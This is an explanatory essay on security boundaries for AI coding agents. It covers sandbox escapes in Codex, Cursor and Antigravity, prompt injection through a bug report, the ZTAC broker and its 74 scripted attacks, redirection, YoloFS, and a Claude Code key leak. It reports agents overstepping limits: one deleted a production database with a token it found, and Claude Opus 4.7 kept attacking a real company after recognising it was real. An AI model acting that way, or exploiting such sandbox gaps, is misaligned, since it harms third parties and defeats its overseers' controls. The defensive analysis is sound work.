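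Google's case is stronger for the permissive sandbox policy than for the editor task. Exploiting the policy required the user to turn off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and to let the agent run commands without asking. Lisichkin replies that people choose that setting when they get tired of approving commands, and that those who then rely on the sandbox are the most exposed. The editor task worked even with Secure Mode on, and only required the user to reopen the project later, which users commonly do.

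The Codex report nearly stalled for a different reason. Fogel submitted it on 7 January 2026, but the reviewers at Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. The model might have complied on another attempt, and nothing would then have stopped the command. OpenAI later rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10, released a fix on 4 February and paid a bounty.

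It was the second known sandbox escape in Codex since September 2025. In the earlier one, Codex used a folder name supplied by the model to decide where the model was allowed to write. This let the model influence its own limits, which Anderson's requirement for a tamper-proof monitor rules out. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes another problem with Git arguments, which researchers reported in June, after the February fix. OpenAI has since fixed it.

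The Cursor hook flaw received a severity score of 8.5. According to *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, either a malicious project or a file created by the agent could exploit it. A trust prompt when a project opens would not have been enough, because the agent could add the hook later.

### Zero-Trust Agent Cells

In October 2026, Commey presented Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), which is designed to close all five kinds of gap. ZTAC works out which object an action would affect before deciding whether to allow it, then checks that the action affects only that object.

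The agent runs in a sandbox called a cell. It can load its own software, read its own signing key and connect to a broker outside the sandbox. It can't read the contents of project files, start programs or open network connections. It has to ask the broker to do these things, and even its messages to the model go through the broker.

The broker handles each request in six stages:

1. It checks the agent's signature and refuses requests that are too old or that it has seen before.
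2. It resolves the request. For a file, it follows any symlinks and records the number by which the file system identifies the file. For a program, it finds the exact copy that it would run.
3. It applies its policy to the resolved request, which it can allow, refuse or hold for a person.
4. If the policy requires approval, it shows the reviewer the resolved request.
5. It carries out the request and checks that it has reached the object it authorised.
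6. It records the result in a signed log. For a permitted request, it has already logged the authorisation before acting.

Suppose the hidden passage in the bug report steers the developer's agent into asking to read a file called "config.txt", which is a symlink to ".env". The reviewer sees a request to read ".env". If the reviewer approves it, the broker follows the path from the workspace one folder at a time, refusing to follow any link that has appeared since the check. It then compares the file's identifying number with the one it recorded.

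The broker can check the agent's requests, but it can't check every file that a test suite opens. It therefore runs each program in another Seatbelt sandbox, whose rules it generates from the same policy. The default policy has 26 path rules, which require approval for likely credentials and for files that other tools may execute. Where a tool recognises a folder by its contents, the rule protects the file that identifies it. The broker also points Git at the project's own repository and turns off hooks and other features that run programs.

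The sandbox for programs is deliberately stricter than the broker. A running program can't ask for approval, so the sandbox refuses whatever the broker would hold for review. Programs also can't use the network or start other programs. This prevents an agent from leaving a process running in the background to change files during a later request.

An approval covers one request from one agent and can be used once, within ten minutes. It applies only to the object that was reviewed, so it stops working if the agent later points a symlink at a different file. For a commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history, the approval covers only the exact changes that were ready to be saved when the reviewer looked.

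ZTAC has 3,164 lines of trusted code, not counting software libraries. The broker is plausibly small enough to meet Anderson's size condition, but the Mac kernel it depends on is not.

### How ZTAC compared with simpler protections

Commey tested ZTAC on 74 scripted attacks, assuming the agent was already compromised. After each attack, a separate check looked for actual harm, such as a secret arriving at a server or a changed file outside the project. The comparison included an allowlist of tools and the same allowlist with a command sandbox, modelled on those in commercial agents. All 74 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent.

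| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and sandbox | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files that other tools run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
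| Agent acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

ZTAC blocked the remaining 58. The two successful attacks disguised a secret and sent it to a permitted destination. ZTAC searches outgoing messages for patterns that look like credentials, but a secret can take too many forms for this to be reliable. Preventing such attacks would require tracking where data came from, as CaMeL does, or keeping secrets away from any agent that can send messages out.

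The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler systems. Eleven attacks involved forged requests or misused approvals, and those systems had no identity checks or approval step to defeat. Real products ask for approval in some situations, so a commercial agent might have stopped some of the attacks. The results for the eight attacks involving files that other tools run are more informative. The command sandbox stopped none of them because it had no rules about sensitive files inside the project.

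The tests also recreated the causes of ten published incidents, including GhostApproval and six of Pillar's seven findings. The allowlist alone stopped none of them, and adding the command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review. These tests ran on ZTAC and the comparison systems, not on the commercial products.

ZTAC's designer devised all the attacks, which involved one small Python project. They show that ZTAC's checks work against known kinds of attack, but another attacker might find new kinds. Nobody has yet connected ZTAC to a commercial agent.

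### Which parts did the work

Commey also removed parts of ZTAC to see which attacks would then succeed. Removing the approval step had the largest effect. Eighteen more attacks succeeded, including 13 of the 14 that the full system had held for review. A reviewer who approved everything would therefore lose much of ZTAC's protection, and approval fatigue makes that a concern.

Without the sandbox around the agent, all ten attempts to bypass the broker succeeded. The agent could read the SSH key directly, edit the stored approvals and delete entries from the log.

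Removing the policy's path rules from the sandbox for programs let seven more attacks succeed. The sandbox still confined programs to the project, but the project contained credentials and files that other tools execute. Five more attacks succeeded when ZTAC classified files by the requested name instead of the resolved file, and two more when approvals no longer depended on the object. One attack appears in both of these counts. Resolving names, ZTAC's most distinctive idea, accounts for fewer of the results than the approval step or the sandbox around the agent.

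Some of ZTAC's protections overlap. It has two defences against an agent that swaps a folder for a symlink between the check and the use. The attack failed in all ten trials with either defence in place and succeeded in all ten with neither. Removing ZTAC's special restrictions on Git let one more attack through, removing the program sandbox let two through, and removing both let five through.

### The same mistakes inside ZTAC

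Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself while building the tests and reviewing the code. In seven of them, a check could approve a name while a different object took effect.

An early version tied an approval to the wording of a request, so an agent could get permission to read a harmless file through a symlink and then point the symlink at a different file. An agent could also get a commit approved and then add other changes to it before committing.

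Three more cases involved folders or the spelling of names. One version protected the last part of a path against a swapped symlink, but not the folders above it. A program could write a file in an unprotected folder and then rename the folder to a protected name. An agent could also get past the rules by creating a sensitive file with its name in capitals, which the developer's editor would still recognise.

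The other two gaps were in the sandbox for programs. ZTAC copied file names into the sandbox's rules without marking them as plain text, so a specially written name could change the rules. A program could also read a protected file through a hard link, which gives the file a second name. ZTAC now refuses to start any program while the project contains a file with more than one name. This closes the gap but also blocks projects that use hard links for harmless reasons. The eighth flaw was an ordinary bug that broke Git's command for comparing files.

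Commey fixed all eight and added tests for them. Commey had set out to eliminate this kind of mistake, yet made it seven times in about 3,000 lines of code. Commey reports that extending the tests kept turning up new aliases, so the list is probably incomplete.

### What ZTAC leaves out, and what it costs

Commey's threat model assumes the attacker controls the model, its software and the initial contents of the project. It excludes flaws in the kernel or the sandbox, hidden channels such as the timing of requests, and attempts to overload the broker. It also excludes secrets disguised in permitted messages and harmful requests that a reviewer approves because the description is persuasive.

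Some attacks need no action by the agent. If a developer copies a repository that contains a malicious editor task, and the editor runs the task, ZTAC has nothing to check. Its guarantees also assume that no program outside ZTAC changes the project during a request, but the developer's own editor could do so.

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight requests for approval. The three that failed were starting another program, creating a virtual environment and reading configuration through Python. It completed only 4 of 7 longer workflows, because one refusal could stop a whole workflow, whereas both simpler systems completed all seven. The three failures involved a build that starts other programs, a virtual environment and a shortcut for committing every changed file. Explicitly selecting the files before the commit would have avoided the last failure, but many projects can't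 be built unless programs can start other programs.

Speed is less of a problem. A request that did nothing took about 4 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to prevent repeated requests. Running a short Python program took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8. But the broker handles one request at a time, so a long test run would hold up any other agent that shares it.

ZTAC currently works only on the Mac. A Linux version would need a different way to protect individual files in the project, because Landlock can't allow a folder while excluding particular files inside it.

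### Did the sandboxes hold?

Cohen and colleagues argue from Pillar's findings that if an agent can write what other systems will later read and trust, "it was never sandboxed in the first place". The agent's blast radius should include everything it can write that the host will later act on.

One reply is that the sandboxes worked and the host trusted the wrong files. Even Lisichkin concedes that Antigravity's sandbox "did its job on the agent", because the harm came from a file the editor ran afterwards. Techzine likewise says the sandbox's protection depends on whether the software outside it treats the agent's files as untrusted.

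That reply doesn't fit all seven findings. Antigravity's sandbox policy was too permissive, Codex ran a trusted command outside its sandbox, and three sandboxes left a route open to Docker's service. Among the other four, Cursor had a rule to protect Git's settings and Antigravity had a list of forbidden settings files, but each missed a case. The reply best fits Cursor's hooks and Python interpreter, where a program outside the sandbox ran a file that the agent was allowed to write.

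Whether the boundary held in those two cases depends on what Cursor promised. If it promised only that the agent's own process could not write outside the project, the boundary held. If it promised that a compromised agent could not run commands on the laptop without approval, the boundary failed. Most users would care about the second promise. In terms of the four questions to ask of any protection, the enforcer for that promise includes the sandbox and every program that automatically runs files from the project.

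Pillar is therefore right to judge the whole product instead of the agent's process alone, but its claim is too strong if taken literally. Coding agents exist to write code that other programs will run, so by that standard no useful coding agent could be sandboxed. A sandbox that shares only the project folder still keeps the agent from reading the cloud key during its session. An attacker who relies on another program to run a file later has to wait, and the developer may notice the file first. Pillar also has a commercial interest, because it sells a product that tracks which files an agent writes and which programs use them. The fixes from Cursor and OpenAI are better evidence that the problems were real.

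Lisichkin argues that the editor should stop automatically running settings that the agent wrote, because no list of permitted or forbidden files can close the gap while it does. Cohen recommends running hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands. Both changes would apply to programs outside the original sandbox.

ZTAC does use a list, and it did well in the tests. Of the eight attacks through files that other tools run, it blocked three and held the other five. But someone has to add a rule for each new tool that runs files automatically, and Commey acknowledges that the list will miss any tool nobody has thought of.

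Docker lists changes to shared project files among the things that cross from its virtual machine back to the host. Reviewers can miss changes to Git hooks, because Git's usual display of changes doesn't include them. Docker's optional store of skills, which are instructions and scripts for agents, can create a similar route between sandboxes. An agent that can write to the store can affect what an agent in another sandbox later does. Docker says sandboxes that share a store are in the same trust boundary.

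A private copy of the repository delays the problem until the developer brings the changes back. None of these measures can detect harmful code in an ordinary test or build file. If the hidden passage in the bug report leads the agent to add a malicious line to a test, and the developer misses it, the line will run with the developer's full permissions the next time the tests run outside the sandbox.

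## Whether redirection is a boundary

Redirection means changing what the name of a file, program or service refers to in the agent's environment, so that the agent reaches a substitute. Several of the protections described so far use it. For example, Docker leaves a placeholder where programs expect a secret, and a bubblewrap launcher can put an empty folder where they expect the developer's home directory.

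Suppose the developer in the running example makes the agent see an empty folder where cloud tools normally keep their key. If the developer has only changed a setting, the key is still on the disk and the kernel will still open it for the agent. If the kernel replaces the folder, the agent has no path to the key. Only the second arrangement can be a security boundary for the key, so it matters what enforces the redirection.

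### Settings that programs follow by convention

Programs get much of their information about the machine from environment variables. One holds the location of the home directory, and another, the search path, lists the folders where the system looks for programs. Many tools also have a variable for the address of the service they contact. Whoever starts the agent can change any of these, so that a cloud tool looks for its key in a substitute folder or connects to a local imitation of the cloud service.

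The kernel passes these variables to a new process as text and does not enforce them. When the process later tries to open a file, the kernel checks the process's account and the file's permissions, and changing the variables affects neither. OpenAI's first network block for Codex on Windows also relied on such variables, which is why Wiesen called it "advisory".

Some launchers clear the environment before they start an agent. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes one, built for an open-source framework whose agents handle reports of undisclosed security flaws. The launcher passes on only a short list of variables, so the agent doesn't inherit the cloud keys and access tokens in the developer's terminal. Any copies of those secrets on disk stay where they were, with the same permissions.

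The protection a cleared environment gives depends on the other controls used with it. For Claude Code, Magpie adds a kernel sandbox, rules for the agent's built-in tools, and confirmation prompts before actions that other people will see. Many other agents get only the cleared environment from the launcher. Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/* warns that such an agent still receives a live connection to the program that holds the developer's SSH keys, and that nothing makes it ask before it publishes code. The agent can also use any credentials the developer lists to let through.

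### A file view that the kernel imposes

Magpie's sandbox for Claude Code hides the home directory from shell commands, except for a list of permitted paths. On Linux, everything off the list is "literally absent" from the private file tree, while on a Mac, Seatbelt leaves file names in place but refuses access. Only the Linux version is strictly redirection, but a sandboxed command can't read a key outside the permitted paths on either system.

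NVIDIA explains that enforcement at this level is stronger than checks in the harness because the kernel applies the sandbox's limits to every process inside, however it started. The harness can inspect a tool call before it runs, but it can't monitor or control what a program started by that call does.

Even when the kernel enforces which files an agent can see, the choice of those files can depend on a convention. *Split the home re-binds by XDG category* (2026) is a design record for a tool that runs Claude Code in bubblewrap with an emptied home directory, then puts chosen folders back. At first, the maintainers had to add a folder by hand for every new development tool. They now rely on XDG, a convention that gives Linux programs separate places for settings, data and caches. Credentials are supposed to be stored with the settings, so the tool puts back only two programs' settings folders.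 It puts back nearly all the data and caches so that installed software works without further changes. The folders for SSH and AWS keys are outside all three places and stay hidden.

According to the record, a program that stored its credentials among its data "would leak" them, and any such program should be checked before it is added. The kernel would still be working correctly, because the launcher would have made the secret visible to the agent.

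A kernel can also redirect only the changes an agent makes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, present YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between an agent and the real files:

1. When a command first changes a file, YoloFS puts a copy in a separate store. The file's usual name now leads the agent to the copy.
2. When a command deletes a file, the name disappears from the agent's view, but the file stays on the disk.
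3. After each command, YoloFS records a snapshot and shows the agent what changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something went wrong.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent can do neither.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task but were still pending the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, and they interrupted the user less often with it.

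Redirecting changes doesn't protect secrets, because a read can't be undone. YoloFS blocks reads from sensitive places, such as the home directory, until the user decides whether to allow them. Because changes are redirected, the agent can't alter the real files during the session, but whether the cloud key stays secret depends on the user's decision.

### A proxy that is the only way out

A network proxy redirects a server name, so a request addressed to the cloud provider goes first to a program outside the sandbox. This is a boundary only if the sandbox blocks every other route. Otherwise, the proxy's address is just a setting that programs can ignore, as it is in Copilot's local sandbox on Windows.

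Apache Magpie makes the same distinction between its own controls. It calls its list of forbidden network commands "advisory", because the list recognises commands by how they begin. It calls the list of permitted sites "the real control", because the proxy checks the destination regardless of which program made the connection. The second list has limits too, since some permitted sites accept uploads and GitHub's command-line tool runs outside the sandbox because it needs the system keychain. For that tool, Magpie relies on a person to confirm each change.

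A proxy that an agent's traffic must pass through is a boundary between the agent and the destinations the proxy refuses, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending information to permitted ones. Even in Commey's Zero-Trust Agent Cells, where a broker is the only way out, a disguised secret could still be sent to a permitted destination.

### A substitute on another machine

A developer can also give the agent a test copy of the service, or a separate cloud account with its own key. The provider then enforces the separation by checking the credential on every request. A test key with no rights in the real account won't work there, even if the laptop's sandbox fails.

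This protection disappears if the agent can find a credential for the original. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes how an agent deleted the production (live) database of a customer of Railway, a hosting company. Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem, found a Railway token on the customer's machine, and decided that deleting the database was a reasonable step.

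Abdelwahab observes that a person knows production from staging "even when the API treats them the same". Railway offers tokens for a single project or environment, and a staging-only token would not have worked on the production database, but this customer's token covered the whole account. Railway concedes that its process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. The company recovered the data and now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours.

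In another case, a sentence in the prompt was supposed to restrict an agent to its substitute targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers on a closed test network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

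In four runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised at some point that the system was real but did not stop. In a different exercise, a newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

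Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found only six in which a model gained access to real systems. A closed network would have prevented all six without relying on the model to judge what was real.

### The argument that redirection only limits damage

The case against counting redirection as a boundary has three steps:

1. Redirection changes what a name refers to, but leaves the agent's permissions as they were.
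2. The original is therefore still reachable under some other name.
3. A compromised agent does what the attacker wants, so it need not use the name it was offered.

If all three are true, redirection protects only against programs that cooperate.

Changing the home directory setting doesn't move the cloud key or change its owner, and the kernel will still open the key for any process in the developer's account. Under Russinovich's definition, any unauthorised way across a boundary has to be a bug. Unix is designed to let a process open its owner's file by its ordinary path, so changing the setting is defence in depth rather than a boundary.

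The second step is false for a file view that the kernel imposes. The developer's account still has permission to read the key, but no path in the private tree leads to it, and a process confined to that tree cannot create one. Knowing the key's exact path doesn't help the agent, because the kernel looks that path up in the private tree. To reach the key, the agent would need a flaw in the kernel, a mistake in what the launcher shared, or help from a program outside the sandbox.

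If the test account is separate and the agent has no other credential, the first step is also false, because the test key never gave the agent permission to use the real account.

A credential proxy keeps the key out of the agent's reach but still lets the agent use the cloud account, so the argument about redirection applies to any harmful request the proxy lets through.

In the argument, redirection is a single act, but it can be two: offering a substitute and withdrawing the original. A setting only offers a substitute and leaves the original available. The kernel and the cloud provider can also withdraw the original. Withdrawal is what protects the key, which would be just as safe if its usual path led nowhere.

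Substitutes matter because they keep ordinary programs working. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was a poor fit for the work, often because it blocked legitimate tests or builds. Repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off altogether. Providing an empty folder for a tool that won't run without one may therefore keep users from turning off the sandbox, which is the real boundary.

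Redirection meets the technical definition of a boundary if the agent can no longer reach the original, but the boundary's strength still depends on what enforces it. For a filesystem view created with bubblewrap, that is the laptop's kernel, which the agent's programs share.

### The running example under each kind

The comparison below assumes that the developer uses one kind of redirection at a time and that the project contains no credentials for the real cloud account.

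- **Settings:** the home-directory variable points to an empty folder, and the network is open.
- **Kernel view:** every process the agent uses has an empty home directory apart from the project, and the network is open.
- **Proxy:** the developer has moved the key into a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy adds the key to permitted requests to the cloud provider and blocks unlisted destinations.
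- **Test account:** the agent has a key to a separate account, and the real key is no longer on the laptop.

In an honest mistake, the agent deletes, overwrites or exposes the wrong thing while fixing the bug. In a compromise, the hidden passage in the bug report gives the attacker full control of the agent. Something is "out of reach" if the agent could get to it only through a flaw in the enforcer.

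| Redirection | What goes wrong | Cloud key | Project | Cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Honest mistake | Usually safe, because tools look in the empty folder | The agent can damage it | Usually safe, because tools find no key |
| Settings | Compromise | The attacker can copy it | The attacker can copy or change it | The attacker can do anything the key allows until someone revokes it |
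| Kernel view | Honest mistake | Out of reach | The agent can damage it | Out of reach |
| Kernel view | Compromise | Out of reach | The attacker can copy or change it | Out of reach |
| Proxy | Honest mistake | Out of reach | The agent can damage it | The agent can do any damage the proxy permits |
| Proxy | Compromise | Out of reach | The attacker can change it, or copy it through permitted destinations | The attacker can do anything the proxy permits while the agent runs |
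| Test account | Honest mistake | The agent can expose only the test key | The agent can damage it | The agent can damage only the test account |
| Test account | Compromise | The attacker can copy only the test key | The attacker can copy or change it | The attacker can misuse only the test account |

Settings usually protect the key from a mistake but not from a compromise. The other three protect the real key equally well in both cases because they don't depend on how the agent behaves.

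None of the four protects the project, since the agent must edit it. Staged changes or a private copy would keep the original intact until the developer accepts the agent's work. The entries for the cloud account cover only the agent's session. If the developer later deploys code that the attacker altered, that code will run in the real account with whatever rights the service has.

### Whether every boundary only limits damage

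One could object that the kernel's view also only limits damage, since even a perfect sandbox lets the agent harm what is inside it. Zhong and colleagues write that a sandbox "only limits the blast radius", and cite agents that deleted project files or leaked credentials accessible from inside the sandbox. Apache Magpie tells its users that its setup "does not eliminate that risk; it reduces it to the project tree".

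Both statements are correct about the session as a whole, but a boundary protects a particular asset from a particular attacker. Microsoft counts the separation between user accounts as a boundary, even though it also leaves people free to delete their own files. In the running example, the kernel's view is a boundary for the cloud key but does not protect the project.

The difference between a boundary and a setting is clearest when an attacker can keep trying. An attacker needs only one successful injection to reach a key behind a changed home directory, but even repeated successful injections don't reveal a key that the kernel has removed from the agent's view.

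The objection is stronger as a warning about where to put the boundary. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, 42% involved harm outside the project. In the rest, the harm stayed inside, where a sandbox that shares the project offers no protection. A developer whose most valuable files are a week of uncommitted changes gains little from giving the agent an empty home directory. A copy of the project or a staging layer would help that developer more.

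### Whether convention is enough for accidents

A second objection is that most losses don't involve attackers, so a setting that prevents ordinary mistakes may be all that most people need. The best evidence for this comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The model took a wrong action of its own in 130 of them, while prompt injection played a part in 21.

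Settings can prevent some of these mistakes. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because Unix shells replace that character with the home directory's path. Shells normally take that path from an environment variable. If the variable had pointed to an empty folder, the agent would have deleted only that folder.

The count of accidents and attacks is less reassuring than it looks, because people are more likely to report missing files than quietly copied secrets. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user knew about the harm, the user noticed at once in 83% and never noticed in 8%. Security researchers reported the unnoticed cases, which typically involved silent theft of credentials. The sample also includes attacks that researchers only demonstrated, so it can't show how often either kind of loss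 happens in everyday use.

Some losses are also easier to repair than others. Among cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to recover from, often because the project's history held the missing files. Another 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. A developer can replace a stolen cloud key but can't undo what the attacker has already done with it.

Convention also fails against a well-meaning agent that keeps looking. A changed home directory works if a tool checks the usual place, finds nothing and stops, but an agent can treat the missing credential as an obstacle to finishing its task. The agent in the Railway case was trying to help its user when it found a token elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data, though the real-world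 effects were minimal.

Written instructions are even weaker. In 56 of the 290 reports, the model didn't follow a user's instruction. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt when shortening a long session. Even a better model can't follow a warning about the production database if the warning is no longer in its prompt.

Settings are therefore reasonable protection against mistakes the developer can reverse. They are poor protection for a long-term cloud key, since one failure can cause more harm than many deleted files. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task requires, which protects against both mistakes and attacks.

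### When a hostile project redirects the agent

Attackers can use redirection too. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852, that let a project control which server received the user's API key. The key authorises requests to Anthropic's models, which are billed to the user's account.

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file in the project folder so that team members can share them. One of those settings was the address of the model service. If a developer opened a hostile project, Claude Code sent requests with the API key attached to the attacker's address before the developer had answered the prompt about trusting the folder. The harness sent the key as part of its normal work, so the attack required neither prompt injection nor a mistake by the model.

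MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) classifies the flaw as insufficiently protected credentials and rates it 5.3 out of 10, or medium severity. That score includes no effect on other systems. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that an attacker with a stolen key could run up a bill and also access files that a whole team had stored with Anthropic. The score therefore seems to understate how useful the key was to an attacker.

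Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. From version 2.0.65, Claude Code sends no requests until the user has accepted the trust prompt. This protects users who decline to trust a hostile project, but gives less protection to those who accept without checking its settings.

The service address was only a setting that no kernel enforced, yet it was enough to expose the key. Such settings are more dependable for attackers than for defenders because they control only the programs that follow them. An attacker needs only an honest program to follow the setting, which it will, whereas a defender is relying on a compromised agent that may ignore it.

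Search paths carry a similar risk, since a planted program can take the place of a standard command. The sandbox described in *Split the home re-binds by XDG category* puts the user's own program folder last in the search path so that the standard command runs instead. NVIDIA warns that an attacker who can change a tool's settings file can redirect sensitive data to an address they choose. It considers two controls mandatory for this kind of threat: the operating system should block the agent from writing outside the project, and only the user should be able to change the agent's configuration files.

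Those write restrictions would not have prevented CVE-2026-21852, because the hostile setting came with the project. A forced proxy could have blocked the connection to the attacker's server, but only if the harness had been behind it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox would not have put it there, because the sandbox covers shell commands and the harness sent these requests. A proxy that held the API key and added it only to requests for Anthropic's domain would also have kept the key from the attacker, whatever address the project supplied.
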